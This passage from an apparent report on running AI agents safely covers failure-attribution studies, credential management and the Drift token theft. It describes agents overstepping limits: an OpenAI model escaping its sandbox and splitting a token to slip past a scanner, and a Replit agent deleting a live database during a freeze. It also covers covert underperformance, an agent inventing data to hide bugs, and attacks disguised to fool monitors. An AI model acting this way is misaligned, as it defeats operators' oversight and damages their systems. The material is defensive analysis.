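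A label that is common in failed runs may be a poor warning sign, because it can also be common in successful ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents running on three models. With one model, "incorrect verification" appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With another, the figures were 94% and 50%, so an alert based on this label would fire on half of the successful runs. How often an error occurs is also a poor guide to how much it matters. In the traces that Deshpande and colleagues studied, badly formatted output and ignored instructions made up 42% of the errors, while failures of outside systems were rare but could be catastrophic.

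Reviewers also need a rule for where to put a label. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts who labeled the *TRAIL* traces were inconsistent about this. When an agent repeatedly called a tool with malformed arguments, they sometimes put the error in the tool's span and sometimes in the model's. The shop could always put the label where the wrong choice first appears, which in the lamp run is the model call that selected all eleven orders.

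### Turning failures into tests

Once a reviewer confirms a failure, the shop can save the ticket and order data and rerun the agent on them in a copy of its systems where no real money moves. In the lamp test, the agent passes if it refunds the two broken lamps or asks the customer which items were damaged. The shop should repeat the test several times, because the model's output is partly random, and run it again whenever the model, instructions or tools change.

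Such tests show whether a known failure has come back, but they do not reveal new kinds of failure and may miss the old one when a customer words the request differently. An engineer might fix the lamp case by adding an instruction about the phrase "the other one", but the agent could still refund everything for a customer who writes "the rest of them". The shop should therefore test several versions of the ticket, including some the engineer has not seen.

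### Finding the step that went wrong

Reviewers spend much of their time finding where a run went wrong, and since 2025 researchers have measured whether models can do this for them. Deshpande and colleagues collected 148 traces containing 841 errors and asked models to name the span and type of each error. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right 18% of the time for research agents and 5% for programming agents. Length was part of the difficulty, since the programming traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens and three of the eight models could not process the full set.

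Zhang and colleagues set a narrower task with Who&When, their collection of 184 logs. The model had to find the decisive error, which they defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best result for identifying the agent that made the error was 53.5%, and the best for identifying the step where it occurred was 14.2%. Models identified the agent most accurately when shown the whole log at once, and usually identified the step most accurately when they went through the log step by step. On the shorter logs, the whole-log method found the right step less often than random guessing would have.

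Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on part of the same collection in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The models found the step in 43% to 52% of the shorter logs and 25% to 39% of the longer ones. The percentages imply that there were only 28 longer logs, so small differences between the models mean little.

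Changing how the model reads the trace has helped even more. Madvil and colleagues, of the evaluation company Deepchecks, had GPT-5.4 judge each span separately and then added checks on the run as a whole. On the *TRAIL* traces, 62% of the errors it reported for research agents and 64% for programming agents had the right span and type. When the same model read each trace in one go, the figures were 15% and 1%. These percentages cover only the errors the model reported, so they do not show how many it missed. The method also fails a whole run by default if any span fails, which could flag nearly every long run. Madvil and colleagues want a better way to combine the results. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) found a similar gap on another collection, where a structured analysis located the faulty step in 28% to 31% of cases and a single reading in 2% to 4%.

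More complete records also help investigators. The logs in Who&When contain what the agents wrote but not what they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that developers could not reliably find the cause of failure in at least 21% of these logs. They collected complete records of 220 failed runs, from which an automated investigator found the right step 30% of the time, compared with 17% when they withheld the inputs and the description of the system. An operator that keeps OpenTelemetry's default of leaving out messages would lose much of this information.

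The investigator did worse, at 26%, when it did not have the correct answer to the agent's task, and the shop usually doesn't have it either. The shop also has to find out which runs failed, whereas every run in these two collections is a known failure.

An approximate location for an error can still save a reviewer time. The method in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) came within five steps of the error in 73% of cases, close enough for a person to start reading there. Mistakes at the beginning of a run are the hardest to find. *TrajAudit* (2026) located 54% to 57% of errors from the middle of programming agents' runs, but only 19% to 26% of those from the first fifth. There are few correct steps to compare an early error with, and the method often picked the later step where the damage became obvious.

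Naagarajan and Streif raise a more basic objection. On three sets of their customer-service runs, a rule that always labels the last step as the point of failure was correct in 67% to 96% of cases, without reading the trace. Most of these failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped when it could still have completed the task, so by convention the label went where the agent gave up, usually at the end. They replayed 596 failed runs to look for a step that had made success impossible, and found one in only 66. On failures with such a step, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

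They propose that researchers report how far a method improves on the best rule that uses only a step's position. By that standard, none of the methods they ran themselves showed a reliable gain on agents' traces, though several published systems did. For many silent failures, the question of which step was to blame may have no good answer, and the shop would do better to ask what information or instruction would have kept the agent working.

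When a decisive step does exist, which step it is can depend on the definition. Zhang and colleagues chose the earliest decisive error. Chen and colleagues use a definition that places the fault with the checker when one agent invents a fact and another, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Both labels are reasonable, and they lead to different repairs.

For now, an operator can use a model to flag where to look and have a person check those places. The flags are more reliable when combined across many logs. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods usually picked the wrong step as the cause of failure in a single log, but correctly identified which agent caused the most failures overall.

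### Attacks spread over many runs

Reviewing runs one at a time misses patterns that only appear across runs. If someone opens forty accounts and claims a $60 refund through each, the shop loses $2,400, but each trace looks ordinary on its own.

Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, built a test for such cases. It has 26 attacks, each spread over several sessions (separate conversations with an agent). In one attack, a user who claims to be an engineer asks which data sources exist. In later sessions, the agent is asked to describe the configuration files, read one that holds database settings, summarise it and encode the summary. In the last session, it is asked to send the result to an outside address. The test also has 14 ordinary harmless cases and 14 harmless ones that resemble attacks.

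Azarafrooz compared three ways of using the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a monitor. One monitor judged each session alone, another read the full log of all the sessions, and the third read only the 50 most notable messages, which a separate program had selected as they arrived. A second model then disguised the attacks by rewriting the sessions that the single-session monitor had flagged, with up to six attempts per session. It made them sound like authorised work but kept details such as web addresses and file names.

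| What the monitor read | Attacks caught before disguise (of 26) | Attacks caught after disguise (of 26) | False alarms on harmless cases that resemble attacks (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 | 14 | 9 |
| Full log | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 selected messages | 25 | 19 | 3 |

After the rewriting, 12 of the attacks contained no session that looked wrong by itself. The full-log monitor caught only five of these, although every log was well within the model's input limit. In six other attacks, the single-session monitor still flagged at least one session, but the full-log monitor missed the attack because most of the log was routine work.

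Another risk of reading many sessions together is that an attacker can plant fragments that look harmless separately but form an instruction to the monitor in the combined log. The attacker can also add a final session claiming that everything before it was an authorised drill. The monitor cannot verify this claim from the log, so if it withdraws its alert, Azarafrooz counts the attack as missed.

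The selected messages gave the best results after the attacks were disguised, but the evidence is limited to 26 invented attacks, monitors from one model family and prompts that Azarafrooz had not tried to improve. The disguises were also aimed at the single-session monitor. An attacker who knew how the program selected its 50 messages might keep incriminating messages out of the selection.

The shop needs a simpler method for the forty accounts. It can count refunds by delivery address and payment card over several weeks, as long as its traces keep a code that links records from the same customer.

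### How OpenAI reviewed a long-running agent

AI laboratories use agents heavily in their own work and have begun to publish what they find. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one kept looking for a way around it. In one test, staff told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system, but the task instructions said to submit them to a public code repository. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then submitted its results to the repository.

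In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an access token in the model's code and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and had its program rejoin them while running, so the whole token never appeared in the code being scanned. OpenAI concluded that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the result.

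OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote tests based on the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done. It also built a monitor that reads the whole run so far for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false.

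Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed case was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. It did no damage only because it timed out, so an operator might reasonably investigate it as a near miss.

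This is useful evidence that monitoring a whole run can work better than checking single actions. But OpenAI tested the monitor on failures it already knew about, and did not publish the number of cases or the false alarm rate. False alarms evidently mattered, since OpenAI kept adjusting the system to interrupt users less. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed, though it could only report what it was able to detect.

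Some misbehaviour involves no forbidden action. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its monitors had mostly missed cases where a model did poor work on safety research without saying so. To catch this, a reviewer has to judge the quality of the work, for instance by comparing it with the same model's work on similar tasks.

### Written reasoning as evidence

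A reviewer has to decide how much weight to give the reasoning that an agent writes before it acts. The token case is a good argument for relying on it. Programs often join two pieces of text, so the code alone might not have looked suspicious. But the model wrote, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was joining them to get past the scanner. The explanation was specific, matched what the code did, and described something the model was not supposed to do. A monitor that reads the reasoning may also be able to pause the run before the agent acts.

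But such admissions may not be typical. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026), pointed out that the known sandbox escapes were mostly attempts to report finished work, which made them easy to notice. A model that escaped for another reason might not announce it. The published cases therefore show that models sometimes reveal what they are doing, but not how often they keep it out of their reasoning.

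Shavit and colleagues warn that a model may not act on what it writes, which is the main argument against relying on written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for this, because one model they tested evidently held information that its written answers left out. They asked small open models which step of a log had gone wrong, and also trained simple classifiers to find the step from the models' activations. That model gave the right answer for at most 14% of the shorter logs, while the classifier found the step in 48%. When they strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that located the error and the parts that produced the answer, the model's score rose to 30%.

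This finding only partly applies to agents in use. The models were much smaller than those behind most commercial agents, and they diagnosed other agents' mistakes instead of explaining their own actions. The classifiers had also learned from labelled examples, so some of their success may have come from learning where in a log errors tend to occur.

An agent's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. The disguised attacks in Azarafrooz's test succeeded largely because the monitors accepted claims that the work was authorised, and an agent's own justification might have the same effect. An operator can reduce this risk by having the monitor score the actions alone, then score them again with the reasoning. A large difference between the two scores is a good reason for a person to read the run.

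An admission that fits the recorded actions is thus strong evidence, while innocent-sounding reasoning is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. If the operator needs to know why an agent acted, it can test the agent's explanation by replaying the run with a change. When Chen and colleagues let their investigator do this, its accuracy in finding the decisive step rose from 30% to 33%. In the lamp run, the agent might have written that it refunded all eleven orders because the customer mentioned "the other one that came broken". The shop could delete those words and run the ticket ten more times. If the agent still refunds all eleven orders in most of those runs, the phrase was not the main cause, and the shop should look at the order search. The replay needs a copy of the shop's systems and the same version of the model, which the vendor may already have withdrawn.

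## 2025 to mid-2026: agents' credentials multiply and have to be tracked

A trace shows what an agent did in one run, but not what it could have done, which depends on its credentials. An operator can easily lose track of these because the agent gets them in several ways.

### How an agent comes to hold credentials

The simplest way to give an agent access is to put a key in a configuration file. A developer who wants the refund agent to look up orders pastes the database key into its settings, and the agent's software reads the key from there. Any other program that can open the file can use the key too. The risk is greatest on developers' laptops, which often hold many keys already. McDaniel (2026), in *AI Agent Threat Response*, reports on machines that criminals broke into during Shai-Hulud, a campaign to steal developers' secrets. More than 44% of them lost over ten valid plain-text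 credentials. Malware had already infected these machines, so laptops in general may hold fewer. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such keys.

An agent may also have a service account. An administrator creates it once, often with a key that never expires, and may copy an older program's broad permissions because that is quicker than working out which ones the agent needs.

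Ordinary employees create OAuth grants by clicking "Allow". The service then issues an access token, which often lasts about an hour. It may also issue a refresh token, which the agent's software can exchange for new access tokens without asking the employee again, so the grant can last for years.

With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an agent reaches a system through an MCP server, a program that offers the agent tools. The server often connects to the system with its own key. Someone who reads the agent's configuration will find the server's address but not that key, and may not learn that the key gives access to the whole order database.

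A browser agent may not need its own credential, because it can work in a browser where a person has already logged in. Websites treat the agent's clicks as that person's, so it can do whatever the person can, and ending the session cuts off both.

One agent can use several kinds of credentials. Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026) gives an example from Roy Katmor, chief executive of the identity company Orchid. An agent that sets up new employees connects to the HR system, the login system, ticketing, payroll and internal applications. Each connection uses an OAuth token, a key, a service account or an account borrowed from a person.

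### Why ordinary access reviews overlook them

In a typical access review, managers receive a list of their staff every few months and confirm that each person still needs their access. The process depends on personnel records. When someone leaves, HR tells the administrators, who close that person's accounts. Agents have no personnel records, so nobody tells the administrators when a company stops using one. Katmor points out that a company may approve an agent, and the software it was built with, without reviewing the accounts the agent uses. Meanwhile, the agent's permissions accumulate.

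The records are also scattered. The help desk lists its OAuth grants, and the payment company lists its keys, usually under whatever name someone typed when creating them. A borrowed account is even harder to spot, because the reviewer sees a current employee with suitable access and approves it. In the shop's case, a reviewer might ask the returns department whether it still needs the payments key. The department would say yes, and the key would stay without anyone mentioning that the refund agent also uses it.

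OAuth grants to outside companies get even less attention. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, found that companies often treat these grants as "set it and forget it", so permissions stay active long after the need for them has changed. It adds that companies usually monitor what their employees do directly, but not what applications do on their behalf. It drew these lessons from a theft in August 2025 that exposed hundreds of companies through a single chatbot.

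### The Salesloft Drift theft

The chatbot, Drift, talks to visitors on companies' websites. Salesloft, now Clari/Salesloft, had bought it in 2024. Many customers connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their sales records and support tickets, and Salesloft held the tokens for these connections.

Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports the findings of Mandiant, the security firm that investigated. From March to June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and searched for secrets. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems.

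*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the attackers used these tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts from August 8 to at least August 18. Salesforce accepted the tokens as valid, so the attackers did not need to exploit a flaw in it. They were apparently looking mainly for more credentials, and searched the copied data for passwords and for keys to cloud services.

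Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, published a detailed timeline of its own case (Cloudflare, 2025). The attackers logged in to its Salesforce account on August 12. On August 14 they spent hours learning how Cloudflare's support system worked, how much data it held and how many requests they could make. On August 17 they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft, which Cloudflare reconstructed from the remaining logs. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them, though it saw no suspicious use of them. Customers sometimes paste such secrets into support tickets, so a credential that can only read tickets may give an attacker many others.

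Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By early September, The Hacker News counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact. These figures don't establish how many organisations lost data, because the first includes possible victims and the second covers only companies that had come forward.

The attackers used the chatbot's tokens from their own computers. The chatbot did not misbehave, so even perfect traces of Drift's conversations would not have revealed the theft. The evidence was in the logs of Salesforce and the other connected systems.

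### How the tokens were withdrawn

On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft asked customers to reconnect, citing a "security issue". As Krebs on Security (2025) noted, this first notice did not mention the token theft. Salesloft also assured customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that the problem did not affect them.

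That assurance was wrong. On August 28, Larsen and colleagues reported that the attackers had also used tokens from Drift's email product on August 9, before the first notice, to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Krebs on Security listed Slack, Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI among the other services whose tokens the attackers had taken.

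By September 5, Salesloft had invalidated the affected OAuth tokens centrally by replacing the keys that Drift used to identify itself. It could not do this for connections that customers had set up with their own API keys, so those customers had to revoke the old key at each outside service and create a new one.

### What the victims could not find out

Cloudflare learned on August 23 that the attackers had used its Drift connection, three days after Salesloft had revoked it. Until then, Cloudflare had no indication that the revocation was related to its own systems. Elastic, a software company, received no notice that the theft had affected it, but checked because it used Drift. It found that the email connection had exposed one account.

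SpyCloud reports in *Salesloft Drift Incident* that it was "previously a customer" of Salesloft and Drift, yet a Drift token could still open its Salesforce data. If the token dated from that earlier contract, it remained valid after SpyCloud no longer needed it.

Companies also had trouble finding out what the attackers had read. Larsen and colleagues told them to open a support case with Salesforce to get the exact queries the attackers had run. Salesloft had sent customers to Drift's administration page for a list of their own connections, but it took Drift offline on September 5. A customer who had not copied the list by then would have had to search each service separately. CyberScoop reported that month that Salesloft had still not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account.

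*The Salesloft incident*, by the identity company Okta, reports that attackers tried a stolen token on Okta's Salesforce account and failed. A list of permitted network addresses can stop such an attempt. According to Clari/Salesloft, all genuine Drift traffic came from known addresses, so a customer that accepted Drift's token only from those addresses would have blocked anyone using it from elsewhere. A customer can set this rule without knowing of a theft, provided it knows the connection exists.

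### A credential inventory

Katmor recommends recording each agent's owner and purpose, the tools it can reach, the credentials it uses, its effective authority and its actual behaviour. An inventory for emergencies also needs an entry for each credential, because that is what someone will have to revoke. The inventory should never contain the secrets themselves.

The owner should be a named person who can decide whether the credential is still needed. The developer who created it is often a poor choice, since developers move to other projects. The inventory should list every program that uses the credential, because revoking it will stop them all. It should also name the system that issued the credential, since that is usually where someone has to revoke it.

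The scope field should list only what the issuing system enforces, so the shop's $100 limit doesn't belong there. The expiry date shows how long a forgotten credential could remain dangerous. The date of last use helps to find credentials that nobody needs, and a recent date on a retired agent's key is a reason for alarm. The last field explains how to revoke the credential and what else will stop working as a result.

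Here is the inventory for the refund agent on Wednesday morning, after the mistaken lamp refunds:

| Field | Ticket token | Order database key | Model vendor's key | Payments key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of support | Database administrator | Lead engineer | Finance manager |
| Used by | Refund agent | Refund agent | Refund agent, test program | Refund agent, returns software, an employee's script |
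| Issuing system | Help desk | Order database | Model vendor | Payment company |
| Scope | Read all tickets | Read all orders | Call any model | Refund any amount to any customer |
| Expiry | 60 minutes, renewed automatically | None | None | None |
| Last use | 09:41 today | 09:41 today | 09:42 today | 09:42 today |
| How to revoke | Remove the grant, then wait for the current token to expire | Disable the service account | Delete the key; tests also stop | Delete the key; returns also stop |

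The payments key needs attention first because it has the widest scope, no expiry date and three users. The employee may have stopped using the script in March, but the key's date of last use wouldn't show this because the refund agent uses the same key all day.

The shop should issue three separate keys and give the agent's key a narrower scope. If the payment company offers only a general permission to issue refunds, as some do, the shop can write a small program that sits between the agent and the payment company. This program holds the real key and refuses any refund that breaks the shop's limits, and the agent gets a credential only for the program. The shop then has another program to maintain, but the $100 limit no longer depends on the model following its instructions.

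An inventory is less reliable at showing what a credential gives access to indirectly. Tickets may contain passwords, as Cloudflare discovered, so permission to "read all tickets" can be riskier than it sounds. The shop could search its tickets for secrets, delete any it finds, and ask customers not to send them.

### From issue to retirement

The best time to fill in the inventory is when someone requests a credential. The request should name the task, the owner and the date the agent will no longer need the credential. An administrator then issues a separate credential for that agent and keeps it in a secrets manager (a protected store that supplies credentials to programs) instead of a configuration file.

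While the credential is in use, the owner should compare its scope with what the agent does. If the order key lets the agent read payment details but it has never done so, the owner can remove that permission. This comparison needs some care, because a permission the agent uses only in December looks unnecessary in June.

Rotation replaces a secret without changing what it permits. The safe order is to issue the new key, switch the agent to it, check in the logs that nothing still uses the old key, and then revoke the old one. Administrators who revoke the old key first often learn that others were using it only when those users complain.

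After the Drift theft, Cloudflare began rotating the secrets of services connected to its Salesforce account every week. At Cloudflare, about four and a half days had passed between the attackers' first login and the export, so a weekly rotation on a randomly chosen day would have had about a 65% chance of falling in that period. It would have helped only if the attackers could not also steal the new tokens, and they had taken the old ones from the vendor that stored them.

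Revoking an old agent's credentials is easy to forget because nothing stops working if they stay active. The operator should revoke them when it ends the workflow, changes vendor or replaces the agent, and then confirm that they no longer work. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance recommends periodically comparing a registry of approved agents with those actually running, and denying access to any agent or key that is not in the registry. This makes a missing entry obvious at once, but it also means that if an engineer repairs an agent at night with an unregistered key, the repair will fail.

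### Delegation and impersonation

So far the refund agent has used its own credentials. Many agents use an employee's instead, so the logs can attribute an agent's actions to the employee. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) gives the example of an agent that uses an employee's token to work in a customer database. If the agent follows instructions planted in a web page to export the customer list, the logs will show the employee exporting it at two in the morning, and no field will record that a machine did it.

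The alternative is delegation, in which the token identifies both the employee and the agent. An OAuth standard called Token Exchange, or RFC 8693, has provided for this since January 2020. Suppose Ana, who works in support, asks an assistant agent to find an order. The agent's software sends two tokens to the company's authorisation server, one for Ana and one that proves the agent's own identity. It also names the system it wants to use and the scope it needs. If the server's rules allow this agent to act for Ana there, it issues a new token with contents like these:

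```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant-agent" },
  "aud": "order-database",
  "scope": "orders:read",
  "exp": 1780000000
}
```

The field `sub` identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and `act` identifies the agent. The token is meant only for the system in `aud`, and `exp` is when it expires, in seconds since the start of 1970. The order database can check what Ana may see and what the agent may do, and record both names. If the agent's software copies an identifier for this token into the trace, an investigator can also tell whether Ana or a colleague delegated to the agent.

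Companies often call the result an on-behalf-of token. An operator should check that it identifies the agent, because Token Exchange also permits impersonation, in which the new token contains only the employee's identity.

Longer delegation chains are harder to control. If Ana's agent passes the work to a sub-agent, the token can contain the first agent's identity inside the second's. But under RFC 8693, the earlier identity is only informational, and the receiving system may base its decision only on Ana and the current agent. A database that follows the standard therefore cannot refuse a request because an untrusted agent handled it earlier. Darinor describes this as a chain that nobody enforces yet.

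Agents should not always act on a person's behalf. In *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, Stevens (2026) decides this separately for each MCP server. In that design, an on-behalf-of token covers one query, the company's own software sends emails after someone approves them, and the agent uses its own identity for a data warehouse.

A sensible rule is for an agent to use the employee's authority when employees are allowed to see different things. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, not just those of the person asking. Such a bot might show an employee a meeting that the employee could not open directly. The refund agent, by contrast, responds to customers' tickets with no employee present, so it should act as itself, with its own narrow key. When Ana approves a refund above $100, a delegated token for that one payment would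 work well.

### Why a revoked token can keep working

Whether revocation takes effect immediately depends on how the receiving system checks the token. If the token is a random string, the receiving system has to check with the issuer whether it is valid. If the system does this on every request, the agent's first request after a revocation will fail.

A self-contained token, by contrast, includes the user, the scope and the expiry time, along with the issuer's digital signature. The receiving system checks the signature with the issuer's public key, confirms that the token has not expired and accepts it. This is fast and works even when the issuer is offline. But because the receiving system does not contact the issuer, it does not find out if the token has been revoked.

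For example, suppose an agent receives a 60-minute self-contained token at 10:00 and an administrator revokes it at 10:05. The issuer's records show it as revoked, but its signature is still genuine and its expiry time is still 11:00, so it may remain usable for another 55 minutes. The refund agent in the lamp run issued about one refund a second, which would add up to 3,300 refunds in that time unless some other limit applied.

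The administrator must also revoke the refresh token. Otherwise the agent's software can simply obtain a new access token at 11:00.

There are several ways to close the gap sooner. The receiving system can check each request against a list of revoked tokens, though this slows requests somewhat. A program between the agent and its tools can block the agent's requests. The issuer can also replace its signing key, but once receiving systems stop accepting the old key, every other token signed with it becomes invalid too, which may interrupt many agents that have done nothing wrong.

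A shorter token lifetime reduces the delay without any of this. If revocation comes at a random moment, a 60-minute token will work for another 30 minutes on average, and a five-minute token for two and a half. However, five-minute tokens require twelve times as many requests to the issuer, and agents stop within minutes if the issuer fails. The export from Cloudflare took just over three minutes, so even a five-minute lifetime would have been long enough for it. Short lifetimes would have done more to hinder the days of exploration beforehand, provided that the attackers could not renew the token.

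Software that receives an agent's requests can cause a similar delay, because some of it checks the agent's permission once and then reuses the result. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, a support agent uses an outside scheduling component that has broad access. An attacker takes over the component, and the agent keeps relying on stored permissions for account changes that should each require a new check. The attacker then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

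Operators can measure these delays in advance. The shop could issue a test credential, make a harmless request with it every few seconds, revoke it and time how long the requests keep succeeding. The result belongs in the inventory, where whoever handles an incident can find it.

### Workload identity

An issuer has to know which agent is asking before it can grant a short-lived token. If the agent proves its identity with a permanent key, anyone who steals the key can request as many short-lived tokens as they like.

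With workload identity, an agent doesn't need a permanent key because the computing platform confirms its identity. The platform can identify the program it started, the machine it runs on and the account it runs under. It gives the program a short-lived, signed identity document. The program presents this to the issuer, which accepts the platform's signature and returns an access token for a particular system. The developer has no secret to paste into a configuration file. SPIFFE, one of the standards in Booth and colleagues' concept paper for NIST, provides these identity documents.

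This works only where the systems trust each other's platforms, and the shop's payment company may accept only an ordinary key. The shop also has to give each agent a separate identity, since ten agents under one platform account would look the same to the issuer.

Workload identity also doesn't protect against planted instructions. An agent that has read them is the same program on the same machine, so it still receives its tokens. Attestation, which the six agencies recommend, doesn't protect against them either. It requires agents to prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code, but planted text changes what the model does without changing the code.

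### Official requests and unfinished standards

The six-agency guidance, published on May 1, 2026, recommends much of this. Under the guidance, each agent should have its own identity and its own keys or certificates. When agents call each other or outside services, both sides should prove who they are. Credentials that expire when the job is complete should replace permanent secrets, and high-impact actions should require credentials issued just in time. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. They should not delegate without approval unless the delegation has an explicit expiry timer and a recorded chain of grants.

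For the refund agent, this could mean a payments credential that covers one order and expires after about a minute. In the lamp run, the agent would have had to request eleven of them, giving the shop eleven chances to refuse. But the program that issues the credentials needs a rule for when to refuse, and the guidance cannot supply one for each business.

The guidance is advisory, and the agencies describe the relevant standards as immature. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, nevertheless predicts that compliance demands will increase, partly because of NIST's agent standards initiatives. It advises companies to keep records of how they reduce risk.

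Most of the basic protocols are finished, while work on applying them to agents is at an earlier stage:

| Purpose | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ask an issuer to revoke a token | RFC 7009 | Finished in 2013 |
| Ask an issuer whether a token is valid | RFC 7662 | Finished in 2015 |
| Exchange tokens, with delegation | RFC 8693 | Finished in 2020 |
| Identify running programs | SPIFFE | Published and in use |
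| Authorise connections to MCP servers | MCP specification | Published, but based on OAuth 2.1, which was a draft at the end of 2025 |
| Carry a user's identity through a chain of services | OAuth transaction tokens | Draft at the end of 2025 |
| Apply identity standards to agents | NIST's concept paper | Comments summarised; no project description by November 2026 |

An operator can therefore use finished standards to implement delegation for a single agent, but it will probably have to write some of its own rules for chains of agents and replace them later.

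### Limiting access or watching behaviour

McDaniel argues that limiting credentials in advance matters more than detecting misuse while an agent runs. An agent with a valid key can look normal until a dangerous sequence of actions becomes clear, and by then it may already have used the key. The Drift theft supports this argument, since the Cloud Security Alliance found that traditional monitoring failed because the activity came from an integration that customers had already approved. Joshua Wright, a security expert cited by Krebs on Security, made a similar point about attackers who stay within a user's existing access. Even an alarm at the start of the export from Cloudflare would have left three minutes to respond.

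But the attackers had been in that account since August 12. They logged in from unfamiliar addresses with unusual software and made queries that a website chatbot had little reason to make. Better monitoring might have caught them days before the export. Logs were also essential afterwards. Obsidian Security, a vendor, observes that only records of an integration's activity show what it touched, since a review of its settings shows just what it could do.

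McDaniel accepts that operators need both. Reading a settings file and sending a web request may each be normal for a programming agent, but a monitor can detect the danger when the agent reads a key from the file and then sends it to an outside address.

The main objection to relying on tight credentials is that an agent can do harm with exactly the access it needs. The patching agent that deleted the firewall logs only partly illustrates this, since narrower file access would have stopped it. In a case from August 2026, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), ABC News reported that an AI assistant had reserved gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The user had not explicitly approved that method. This example is also unclear, because a booking system should not normally let one customer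 remove another, so weak access control on the gym's side may have been part of the cause.

The refund agent is a cleaner test because its job is to pay out money. Suppose the shop limits its payments key to $100 per refund and two refunds per ticket, and the key works only from the shop's own server. A person handles larger cases. The monitoring is the same as before: a rule for multiple refunds, a model that reads every run, and counts by address and payment card.

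| Problem | The narrower key | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven refunds for two broken lamps | Stops the agent after two, which may be the wrong two | Flags the second refund, but the rest take only seconds |
| $38 refund for a kettle the customer merely disliked | Allows it | The model may notice |
| Forty accounts that each claim $60 | Allows it | Counts over several weeks may reveal it |
| A thief who uses the key from another computer | Blocks it | Agent traces show nothing; the payment log would |

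The narrower key works best against theft and runaway actions, and nobody has to recognise the problem for it to work. It does little to stop bad decisions that look like good ones, because a payment company cannot tell from an amount and an order number whether a kettle is broken. McDaniel's order of priority is therefore right for stolen keys, but a shop that followed it and neglected monitoring would keep paying refunds for kettles that were not broken.

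Limits on each run and each refund also allow larger losses than they may seem to. If the agent runs 200 times a day and can issue two refunds of $100 per run, it could still give away $40,000 in a day. A daily limit would reduce that amount. If the shop normally refunds about $5,000 a day, it could set the limit at $8,000, but it would then have to raise the limit after a holiday or leave customers waiting.

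Some controls combine the two approaches. McDaniel recommends honeytokens, which are fake credentials that no legitimate program has a reason to use. If someone tries one, the operator learns that a person or an agent has been looking for keys. The six agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. In the lamp run, such a rule could have suspended the agent's payments key after a second refund until a person looked at the ticket. A customer with two broken parcels would sometimes have to wait, and the program that suspends the key would need its own credential, with an owner and an inventory entry.

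## 2025 to spring 2026: early incidents and the first response procedures

In some of the first widely reported agent incidents, the agents used access that their users had given them or had left in a file. No attacker or stolen credential was involved. Afterwards, the users had to work out what had happened and whether they could get their data back.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. He was building an app for SaaStr, the community he had founded for people who start software businesses. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) describes the test using his posts. The posts were enthusiastic until July 18, when he complained that the agent had been hiding bugs with invented data and reports. The agent then deleted the app's live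 database.

It did so during a code freeze, when Lemkin had told it to change nothing. SaaStr says the deleted database held records on 1,206 executives and profiles of at least 1,196 companies, and that the agent had been warned eleven times in capital letters. According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. It could reach the live data because Replit used the same database for testing and the finished app, which Lemkin had not realised. The freeze existed only in the conversation, much as the refund agent's $100 limit exists only in its instructions. On July 20, Lemkin wrote that nobody could enforce a freeze on a service like Replit, and seconds later the agent broke another freeze.

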